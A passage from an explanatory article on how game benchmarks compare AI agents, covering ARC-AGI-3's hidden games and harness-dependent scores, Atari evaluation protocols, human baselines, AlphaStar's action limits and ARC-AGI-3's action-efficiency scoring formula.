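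Secrecy provides much of the protection that outside design provides in other benchmarks. Of the 110 unpublished games, 55 are semi-private, which means that the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are fully private and are used for the annual contest. The foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so that practice on the public set would help less. Entrants can neither change the hidden games nor tune their agents on them, whereas a researcher who uses 57 famous Atari games can't guarantee both.

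The table compares the testbeds on both counts.

| Testbed | Who set the difficulty | What a language model may know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games in ALE | Commercial designers | Decades of guides and discussion |
| *StarCraft II*, full game | A commercial studio | Strategy guides and match reports |
| *StarCraft II* mini-games | The research side | The published tasks and papers about them |
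| AI GameStore | A language model and the researchers | How to play the originals |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The foundation's own studio | The format and the 25 public games |

No testbed in the table is both completely independent and completely novel. A game has to be on the market for years before anyone can be sure that people find it challenging and enjoyable, and people write about it during that time.

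### Newer models on the new games

Hidden games have not kept ARC-AGI-3 difficult for long. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. The scores since then, all from the same 55 games, are:

| 2026 | Model | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
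| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept between turns | 99.9% |

The spring scores come from ARC Prize's study of recorded games, the July score from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the September scores from ARC Prize's report on Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December. Part of the rise comes from the software around the models, whose proper role is disputed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain to settings alone.

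The July results also show why the public games are a poor guide. The best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.78%, but Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public ones with Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and uses that program to plan. The public games are easier, which accounts for some of the difference. Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which they could do only because they could see the score on each test game.

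Memorised games are unlikely to explain Astra's result, because the semi-private set was never published. The contest also supports this, since entries run without internet access on the most closely guarded games, and the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. Keeping games hidden doesn't rule out heavy practice on invented games in the same format, which the foundation suspected had happened with its older puzzles. The contest allows this kind of preparation. Frieder further trained one submission on recordings of the agent's own play, but did no training on the test games.

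AI GameStore has no comparable series of scores. Its published results cover seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have replaced the strongest of them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, so AI GameStore's 8.5% is very weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would do on the same hundred games.

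## Sharing exactly the same test

Keeping a game hidden prevents people from preparing agents for it, but it also prevents other groups from running the test themselves. The fourth advantage Vinyals and colleagues give applies to games that are shared, which run anywhere with the same interface and behaviour. If laboratories in Montreal and London load the same *Space Invaders* file into the same version of ALE and send the same button presses, they get the same screens and points. A third group can then compare its own agent's score with theirs without rerunning either agent.

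Two groups can share exactly the same game and still differ on the rest of the test, which includes the rules for training the agent, ending an episode and choosing which score to publish. For a language model, it also includes the harness.

### Four ways to run the same Atari game

By 2017 hundreds of papers had used ALE. Machado and colleagues found that these papers followed many different procedures, and that later papers often ignored the differences when comparing scores. This was partly because rerunning someone else's agent under your own rules takes about as much computing as the original experiment, so it is tempting to copy the published score. The four differences below look minor, but each can change a score or the order of two agents.

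Some groups end a training episode when the agent loses a life, others only at game over. Suppose an agent makes 15 decisions a second, values each reward 1% less for every decision it has to wait, and can start scoring again two seconds after dying. Under the game-over rule, a death delays all later rewards by 30 decisions, which reduces their value to 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the agent learns that dying loses it about a quarter of its expected future reward. Under the lost-life rule, it learns that dying loses it all future reward, so it becomes far more careful. This caution can be a disadvantage, because losing a life is sometimes worthwhile. The *Q\*bert* agent that repeatedly sacrificed a life and won it back would have had much less reason to do so under the lost-life rule.

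Measuring training in frames rather than episodes gives each agent the same amount of practice. Bellemare and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes of at most 18,000 frames. Under this rule, an agent that survives for one minute per episode gets 18 million frames of practice, and one that survives the full five minutes gets 90 million. In many games better play makes episodes longer, so an agent that improves early also gets more practice than its rivals, which widens its lead. Machado and colleagues recommend training for a fixed number of frames and playing the last episode to its end, which adds too few frames to matter.

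Most agents repeat each chosen action for four or five frames, a setting called frame skip. This speeds up the experiment and makes learning easier, because fewer decisions separate an action from its reward, but the agent can't change its action during those frames. It can also miss objects that appear only in skipped frames. In their first paper on DQN, in 2013, Mnih and colleagues used a skip of four in every game except *Space Invaders*, where they used three because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to an agent looking at every fourth frame.

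Frame skip also makes it unclear how much an agent has practiced. Mnih's 2015 paper gives the training time as 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames last less than ten days, so the two figures agree only if each counted frame stands for four frames on the console. A group that took "50 million frames" to mean console frames would give its own agent a quarter of the practice. Machado and colleagues recommend including the skipped frames in the total.

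**Which version of the agent to report.** Learning agents don't improve steadily. Suppose one scores 2,000 halfway through training, 5,000 at the three-quarter mark and 1,500 at the end. A group that saves copies during training and publishes the best one reports 5,000, while a group that tests only the final copy reports 1,500. The best copy shows that training produced a good player, but its score is inflated because picking the highest of many scores favors copies that happened to get easy games. The final copy's score doesn't have this bias, but it depends on when the researchers stopped training. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting training scores at several points, which in this example would show both the peak and the collapse.

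They also recommended a way of adding randomness to the games, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses.

### Game files, licences and versions

Sharing a game also requires permission to copy it. ALE's code is free software, but its licence doesn't cover the games, which remain under their publishers' copyright. *Boxing*, *Freeway* and *Pitfall!*, for example, came from Activision, which now belongs to Microsoft. For years researchers had to find the game files themselves, often on collectors' websites. Since 2024 the Farama Foundation's Python package for ALE has included them, so one command installs both the emulator and the games. This solves the practical problem of finding the files and reduces the risk of using a different edition of a game, such as a cartridge made for European televisions, which ran at 50 frames a second instead of 60.

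Blizzard still controls *StarCraft II*. The game has been free to play since late 2017, and Blizzard provides a version for Linux, which most research computers run, under a licence written for AI and machine learning. Researchers must agree to the licence to open the download. They can all obtain the game, but they can't inspect or repair its code.

A commercial game also changes over time. Blizzard has adjusted the costs and strengths of StarCraft II units many times to keep the three factions balanced for human players, so an agent trained on one version may meet slightly different armies in the next. The commonly used Linux version, 4.10, dates from 2019, and the game people play has changed since then. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 set of small battles for teams of agents, used version 4.6.2 in its paper, and its developers warned users that those scores were not always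 comparable with scores from 4.10. A reported win rate is therefore incomplete without the game's version number.

Open-source games avoid most of these problems. Anyone may copy *NetHack*, keep an old version and read its code. But few open-source games have had a studio's design budget or millions of players.

### What a harness keeps between moves

With language models, the harness is the part of the test that differs most. A model keeps no memory between requests, so before every move the harness has to send it whatever it should know about the game so far. Many current models also write a long private chain of reasoning before they answer, and the harness determines whether that reasoning is still available on the next move.

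ARC Prize now tests models on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. According to its testing policy, the Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and it uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

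Suppose a model works out on its twelfth move that a blue block is a key and plans to push it left three times. The Provider Adapter keeps that plan available on move thirteen, but the Standard harness keeps it only if the model wrote it in its notes. Otherwise the model has to work it out again and may reach a different conclusion.

The effect on GPT-6 Astra was large. ARC Prize tested the model on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

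| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best result, at different effort levels. When both run at the "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every level. Higher effort made the runs cheaper because the model finished games in fewer moves and so made fewer requests.

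TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", a setting that should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that Astra's gain came more from a better record of the game so far than from keeping old chains of thought. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text in which models are billed, and were about 3.7 times faster.

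### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had argued for the adapter's two features in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled the company because the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. Its staff reviewed the model's attempts and traced the low score to two causes in the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it spent a long time reinterpreting the game each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single ARC-AGI-3 frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit allows at most 42 frames. An agent that needs more moves than that to understand a game begins to lose the evidence from its first experiments.

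OpenAI replaced these features with retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it uses in its own products. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed. It was also testing its own model on games that anyone can study, though it had no obvious need to tune anything, since both settings already existed.

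The same model did much better on the same games with an outside harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% with it.

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Zeng and colleagues reran the games where they scored poorly and kept the better score. This inflates the scores in the last row, but hardly by enough to explain a 57-point gap. So a score on these games means very little without the name of the harness.

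### Scores on the public games

The strongest claims for harnesses nearly all come from the public games, because outsiders can't run their own software on the other games unless ARC Prize agrees to run it for them. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report, says that researchers at the chip company NVIDIA reached 100% with Claude Opus 5 and a harness that manages the model's memory and supervises its work, against 30% for the model alone. The 30% matches the model's official score on the semi-private games, while NVIDIA's 100% was on the public ones. The two scores therefore come from different games as well as different setups, and the gain from the harness alone could be larger or smaller than 70 points.

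News reports made the same mistake with OpenAI's result. The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but the first figure is from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize publishes its public games for research and development and does not use them for its verified scores. Under its policy, it monitors the gap between scores on the public and hidden games, since a narrowing gap could mean that the hidden games have leaked. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, but ARC Prize's documents conflict. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report describes the hidden games as harder, while the policy describes the public games as harder, so semi-private scores are expected to be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report.

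There is similar uncertainty about the Duke University harness, which took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The Decoder took this as a sign that custom-built strategies don't transfer to unfamiliar games. That may be right, but this harness mainly gives the model a searchable record of its play, which isn't a strategy for a particular game. Two games are also too few to tell whether the harness doesn't transfer or the second game was too hard for the model. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors have since won first place in the paper track of the 2026 ARC Prize contest with an approach of this kind.

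### The scores in December 2026

Models from several companies have now passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. Other recent models still score far lower, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05%, a DeepSeek model from October at 5.81% and Inkling 2 Small, from November, at 2.55%.

The page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, although the testing policy says each result will be clearly labelled. The top scores seem to come from the Provider Adapter, since those for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match adapter scores published elsewhere. GPT-5.6's 7.78%, in the same column, comes from July's official harness. The column therefore shows a jump from 8% to 100% in about two months, but part of that is due to a change of test. TNW admitted that its launch coverage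 had put Astra's 99.9% next to the 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

Faisal gives the Standard scores for some of the same models, which allows a fairer comparison. The adapter figure for Fable 5.2 comes from the *Results* page. I take it to be an adapter score because Faisal gives the Standard score as 81.2%.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
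| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Progress under a fixed harness was still very fast. OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% by December. But which model comes first depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under the Standard harness and comes third with the adapter. The adapter scores are all so close to 100% that they are hardly useful for ranking these models any more, while the Standard scores are well spread out. Some of that spread probably reflects how well each model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than solving unfamiliar games.

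ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences in either column may be luck. The policy also limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run in the earlier table cost more than $17,000.

Some models have no score because secrecy limits who can take the test. ARC Prize requires any company whose model it tests not to keep the hidden games. Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5 required the company to retain data, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The *Results* page still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. Atari games don't have this problem because they aren't secret.

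### Pokémon runs in 2025 and 2026

The first *Pokémon* games are long role-playing adventures in which the player explores a region, trains creatures and collects eight gym badges before a final series of battles. From early 2025, people streamed language models playing them live, and viewers naturally compared the models. The tools differed a great deal:

| Model and game | What the harness supplied | How far it got |
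|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red*, 2025 | Screenshots, some facts from the game's memory, a file for notes, a tool for walking to a chosen spot | Three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, 2025 | Screenshots, a text map built from the game's memory, helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles | Finished the game |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, *FireRed*, 2026 | The screen only | Finished the game |

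The first two rows can't show that Gemini was the better player. *Red* and *Blue* are almost the same game, but only Gemini had a map of everywhere it had been and a specialist for the hardest puzzles. Joel Zhang, the independent engineer who ran the Gemini stream, told viewers not to treat it as a benchmark for this reason. Zhang also kept improving the harness during the first run, which took about 813 hours. A second run took about half as long, but it used both the finished harness and a newer version of the model, so nobody can say how much time each one saved.

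GPT-5.6 Sol finished its game without a map or data from the game's memory, which is much better evidence of the model's own ability than a run with those aids. The 2025 harnesses made up for weak vision and poor navigation, and this model evidently didn't need that help. But every model had probably been trained on a good deal of text about *Pokémon*, and a harness without tools doesn't remove that knowledge.

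A harness can also let the model make its own tools. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that starts with no stored memory, no hand-made tools and nothing specific to the game. While it plays, the model saves memories, writes reusable skills, starts helper agents and revises its own instructions. With this harness, the model got through the early and middle parts of *Pokémon Red* and *Emerald*. Zhang gave Gemini a route-finder in advance, but if a model writes its own during the run, it seems fair to credit the model with the result.

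### The bare model or the system people use

The disagreement over harnesses is about what a test should compare. One position is that every model should face the same minimal conditions. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, its leaderboard used an identical prompt for every model and no custom software. The Decoder reported that the foundation wanted the test to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system for the task. A model with general intelligence should handle a new game without outside help. Identical conditions also make it possible to compare companies, since no company gets credit for clever engineering.

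Schema is a good example of what worries the foundation. Its developers decided that the model should write the rules as a program and test them against the history of the game, which is a large part of solving these puzzles. A model that plays well inside Schema has been told how to approach the problem, though not the answer.

OpenAI argues instead that a test should use the settings people actually use. It trains and deploys its models to reason before each action with their earlier reasoning still in view, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them in a condition they were never trained for. OpenAI adds that no test measures a model in isolation, because somebody always has to choose the prompt, the settings and the harness. The history of the official harness supports this. ARC Prize announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, a series of posts from around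 June, that it had reworded its default prompt to invite models to carry information forward between moves. So the minimal harness also included a choice about memory, and that choice changed from one model to the next.

I find the argument about training convincing but limited. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and machines exactly the same procedure, but no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI's recommendation is not entirely neutral, though, because OpenAI asks people comparing models to use tests with retained reasoning, compaction and its own interface, and a rival's model may work best with something else.

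François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings if they are open to every customer and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reports. He acknowledges that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies with different settings, but considers it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning meets his conditions, but Schema and the Duke harness don't. The rule is sensible, though it will get harder to apply as companies build more tools into their standard products. For example, a feature that lets a model keep a searchable record of its work could be an ARC-specific aid this year and an ordinary setting next year.

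ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, reasoning that the two harnesses measure different things. The adapter score is more useful for choosing a model to run a long task, while the Standard score is better for judging how much a model can do with little support. The Standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes.

The ARC Prize contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, standardises the computing budget. Entrants may build any harness they like, but it has to run on the same hardware, within the same time limit and without internet access. Frieder's agents, for example, tested guesses about a game's rules with short series of moves. They saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that outlasted the model's limited working memory. Anyone can check that the conditions are equal, but the scores compare whole systems and can't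 be used to rank the models inside them. Frieder had to remove parts of a 176-billion-parameter model and store much of the rest at three-bit precision to fit it on one graphics card, so even the model differed from the one other people download.

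## Comparing agents with human players

Vinyals and colleagues listed a pool of keen human players as the fifth advantage of games, because researchers can then measure an agent against highly skilled people. In their own results, the comparison depends heavily on which person is chosen. In one of the seven *StarCraft II* mini-games, the player commands a few marines against roaches, a tougher kind of unit. The best agent averaged 101 points, about two and a half times the 41 averaged by a DeepMind games tester but less than half the 215 averaged by a grandmaster (a player in the top rank of the online league).

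A human score is hard to interpret without knowing who played, how much they had practised and what limits they played under. For instance, AI GameStore uses the median score of about ten newcomers who each had two minutes per game. Atari researchers have used three very different kinds of player.

### Atari's beginner, tester and record holders

In the ALE paper, Bellemare and colleagues reported the average score from five episodes by a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600. They wanted to give a rough idea of their agents' level and said that accurate human benchmarks were beyond the paper's scope. They also doubted whether human play was a suitable measure, because people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge of the world that is hard to build into a general agent.

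Mnih's 2015 paper on DQN compared the agent with a professional games tester instead of a beginner. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes, using the same emulator as the agent, without sound and without being able to pause or reload a saved game. DQN passed 75% of the tester's level on 29 of 49 games. The paper's title, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, is based on this comparison, and the researchers chose the 75% threshold themselves.

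Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) disputed such claims in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, using human world records as the reference instead of the tester's scores. The table compares DQN's 2015 scores with all three references on the five games that the beginner also played. The last three columns give human-normalised scores, where random play is 0 and the reference human is 1.

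| Game | Beginner | Tester | World record | DQN against beginner | DQN against tester | DQN against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 620 | 8,503 | 1,000,000 | 14.2 | 0.70 | 0.006 |
| *Seaquest* | 156 | 20,182 | 999,999 | 59.6 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| *Boxing* | −2 | 4.3 | 100 | – | 17.1 | 0.72 |
| *H.E.R.O.* | 6,087 | 25,763 | 1,000,000 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| *Zaxxon* | 820 | 9,173 | 83,700 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

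*Boxing* has no figure against the beginner because the beginner did worse there than random play, which makes the scale meaningless. In that game, DQN scored 71.8 points and the beginner scored −2. DQN is therefore far above human level on all five games compared with the beginner, on one compared with the tester, and on none compared with the record holder. Toromanoff's group also tested Rainbow, one of the strongest agents of the time, and its median score was only a few per cent of the world record.

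Comparing agents with world record holders gives a fair reason to question the word "superhuman", but a world record is an odd standard too. A record holder may have spent years on one game, and the record is the best of many attempts, whereas researchers average an agent's score over many episodes. Most Atari experiments also stop an episode after at most 30 minutes, while a record attempt can last for hours, so Toromanoff's group let its agents play on unless they got stuck.

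The human tester's scores have also changed. Since about 2016, most papers have used a second set, in which the human averages 12.1 at *Boxing* instead of 4.3. DQN's score of 71.8 in that game is 17 times human level on the older set and 6 times on the newer one.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the human tester on all 57 standard games, after nearly 80 billion frames of training, or about 42 years of play. Kapturowski and colleagues (2022) cut this to 390 million frames, or 75 days, in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. The human records have lasted longer. In *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Fan and colleagues' agent broke 24 of them within a billion frames, but more than half were left unbroken.

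All of these agents had more practice than the tester. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer and colleagues gave their agent the same two hours per game, and its interquartile mean score over 26 games was slightly above 1. This is stronger evidence that a machine can learn as quickly as a person than a higher score after 42 years of play.

### Seven kinds of fairness

Practice is one of several conditions that can differ between people and programs. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) starts from a common view in sport that a contest is unfair if circumstances that shouldn't affect the game substantially favour one side. It then lists seven ways a person and a program may differ.

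| Kind of fairness | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both receive the same information in the same form? | A person has to click on a unit to see its health, and a program may receive the health of every visible unit at once |
| Output | Do both have the same actions, speed and precision? | A person moves a mouse, and a program may simply name its target |
| Experience | Have both played for the same time, under the same conditions? | Two hours of practice against years of simulated play |
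| Knowledge | Can both use what others have compiled about the game? | Tables of chess openings |
| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | Energy used, or the money the system costs |
| Psychological | Do emotions and tiredness affect both? | Fear or fatigue in a long match |
| Common-sense | Do both know the same things about the world? | That coins are worth collecting and dragons are dangerous |

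People mostly enforce the input and output conditions on each other, for example through weight classes or bans on performance-altering substances. They treat the other five as part of a player's skill. A chess player who has memorised more openings earns praise, but a program that looks them up in a table may seem to be cheating. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov objected that IBM should have released the program's earlier games before the match. IBM's team had prepared openings with Kasparov in mind, although none of that preparation came up in play.

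Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is impossible, because a program equal to a person in all seven respects would have to be essentially a flesh-and-blood human. That seems right, but most questions don't require equality in all seven. Researchers mainly have to equalise input and output to test whether an agent has better tactics than a person, while experience and common sense matter more for testing whether it learns faster. Canaan and colleagues mainly object to inferring human-level intelligence from one victory. They still see value in unequal contests, since later researchers often repeat the result with fewer advantages for the machine.

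### AlphaStar's eyes and hands

In January 2019, DeepMind showed recordings of its *StarCraft II* agent, AlphaStar, beating two professional players, TLO and MaNa, five games to nil each. All the games used the same map and one of the three factions, Protoss. TLO normally played Zerg, so he was competing outside his specialty. Each player also faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so he could not study his opponent between games.

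The critics focused on how AlphaStar saw the game and issued commands. In the recorded games, AlphaStar saw every area visible to its units at once, while a person sees one screenful plus a small overview map. In a live match on the day of the broadcast, MaNa beat a new version that had to move a camera around the map, as a person does. The camera may not explain the result, because the new version had also trained for only about a week, and MaNa repeatedly threatened its base with a transport ship, so its army kept turning back.

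The other complaint was about "micro", the fine control of many units in battle. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and took about 350 milliseconds on average to react. But an average doesn't show how fast the program can act during a fight. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 300 actions over any minute and 50 over any five seconds, but all 50 could fall within two seconds, a rate of 1,500 a minute. A person's count also includes many wasted clicks, made to keep the fingers moving, while nearly all of AlphaStar's actions have a purpose and land exactly on target.

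In October 2019 DeepMind published a version with tighter limits, which it had worked out with TLO. All agents now used the camera and could take at most 22 actions, including camera movements, in any five seconds. One such action can register as up to three on the game's own counter, so this limit isn't directly comparable with the January cap. Each time the agent looked at the game, it also chose when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so a surprise attack could come between looks. It played anonymously on the public European servers with all three factions and reached grandmaster rank with each, above 99.8% of ranked players.

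The October result is much better evidence than the ten recorded wins, because it covers many opponents, maps and factions under limits that a leading professional had accepted. It still doesn't settle how agents compare with human players, because AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties instead of a picture, and it had learned from hundreds of thousands of recorded human games before practising against itself.

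Whether AlphaStar's micro, its fast and precise control of individual units, was unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Canaan and colleagues cite the commentator Huang, who argues that AlphaStar was meant to help solve complex real-world problems, so it was good that it could find a strategy that made full use of its strengths. A fast, precise controller would be useful in a power station, for example. But a researcher who wants to know whether the agent's strategy was better than MaNa's has to remove its speed advantage first.

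OpenAI's agent for the team battle game *Dota 2* drew similar complaints. It reacted in 200 milliseconds, within human range, but it interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for people. It beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public over four days, but one human team beat it ten times in a row. A team that can play an agent repeatedly may find weaknesses that the champions had no time to look for, so the human players' experience matters as much as the agent's.

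### What people know before they start

Speed and practice usually favour the machine, and common sense has usually favoured people. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids dangers and fetches a key to reach a goal. They didn't explain the goal or the objects to the players. They then changed the game's appearance, while keeping its layout and rules, so that each version removed one thing people could have guessed:

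- plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, so a key no longer looked like a key;
- the pictures changed places, so that dangerous things looked attractive;
- patterns covered the background, so that objects no longer stood out;
- ladders and platforms lost the look that suggests climbing or standing;
- objects of the same kind looked different from one another.

People finished the original game in about two minutes. Replacing its pictures with blocks roughly doubled that time, and a version that combined several such changes took more than 20 minutes. Players benefited most from their most general assumptions, that the world consists of separate objects and that things that look alike behave alike. Recognising a particular thing, such as a key, helped less.

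Dubey and colleagues also ran a learning agent that started with no prior knowledge, so it took about as long to learn the game with or without the pictures of keys and ladders. It learned more slowly when similar objects no longer looked alike, probably because its image-processing network relies on the same visual pattern meaning the same thing everywhere.

When a person learns an Atari game in two hours, much of the learning took place in childhood. The experiment shows that "two hours of practice" leaves out this earlier learning, though it doesn't make the person's result less impressive. A language model also brings prior knowledge, and may have been trained on a walkthrough of the game.

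The ARC Prize Foundation tried to equalize this prior knowledge between people and agents by limiting its games to core knowledge. People playing these games can still use the general assumptions that helped players most in the 2018 experiment, but they no longer have recognizable pictures to guide them.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent against people

ARC-AGI-3 builds the human comparison into the score itself, which the foundation calls relative human action efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules. Let h be the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a the number the agent used. The score for a completed level is

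S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the agent can reason for as long as it likes between them.

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, where a plain ratio would give it 50%. The ARC Prize Foundation chose this formula to separate near-human play from clearly worse play, and took the idea of scoring both success and path length from tests of robot navigation. It scores each level separately because levels differ in length. In the game *vc33*, level 1 takes people fewer than 5 actions and level 6 takes about 50, so level 6 would far outweigh level 1 in a total count.

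A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, because the first level is a tutorial and later ones combine what the player has learned. In a game of n levels of which the agent completes k,

game score = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) ).

The first term is a ceiling that keeps an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very fast. The total score is the plain average over all games.

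Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on each of five levels. An agent uses 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first three, then fails.

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | failed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | not reached | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 1.6875 |

The agent finished 60% of the levels, but weighting the levels limits its game score to 6/15, or 40%. Counting the extra actions in simple proportion would reduce the score to 18.3%, and squaring that proportion for each level reduces it to 1.6875/15, or 11.25%. An agent can therefore understand a good part of the game and still get a low score on ARC-AGI-3.

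Testing also stops when the agent has used five times the human median for a level. Because levels come in order, an agent that takes very long to grasp level 2 also loses the chance to play levels 3 to 5 well, and in a five-level game those are worth 80% of the score. The foundation considers the effect of stopping negligible because a level finished at that point would earn only 4%, but this counts only the loss on the level itself.

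The cap of 1.15 gives an agent a little extra credit for beating the baseline on one level, which can make up for a weaker result on another. (The foundation's April 2026 report prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but its text and the current rules both set the cap at 1.15.) An agent that uses 9 actions on each of the first four levels in the example scores 1.15 on each. If it then uses 11 on the last level, its weighted average is 104%, which the ceiling cuts to 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level, but under its own formula an agent can also score 100% after falling slightly short on one level.

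### Who the human baseline is

At launch, the baseline was the second-best human on each level, and the cap was 1.0. ARC Prize's change log records the switch to the median player and a cap of 1.15. The baseline changed because, on at least one level, a player couldn't know the shortest route at the start, so a single lucky choice could set the standard for everyone. The cap was raised because one poor level could leave a tester below 100% even if they beat the baseline by a wide margin on most levels.

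Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 actions. An agent that uses 20 would have scored (12/20)², or 36%, against the second-best player, but it scores 100% against the median. ARC Prize put the overall effect of switching to the median at half a percentage point. The effect was bound to be small for the models of that spring, which scored below 1%, but the choice of baseline matters a great deal for an agent that plays about as well as people do.

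The median used as a level's baseline also counts only the players who completed that level. If four or five people finish, the baseline is the third-fastest result, and if two finish, it is the slower one. In the game *bp35*, two of 14 people reached the end, so the baseline for the last of its nine levels comes from the two most successful players. That level carries a fifth of the game's weight.

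This is the source of the much-quoted claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. Since the foundation kept any game that at least two of about ten testers finished, the claim means that some untrained people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's own figures for the 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished *r11l*, but only two of 12 finished *sp80*, and fewer than half of the players finished on 15 of the 25 games.

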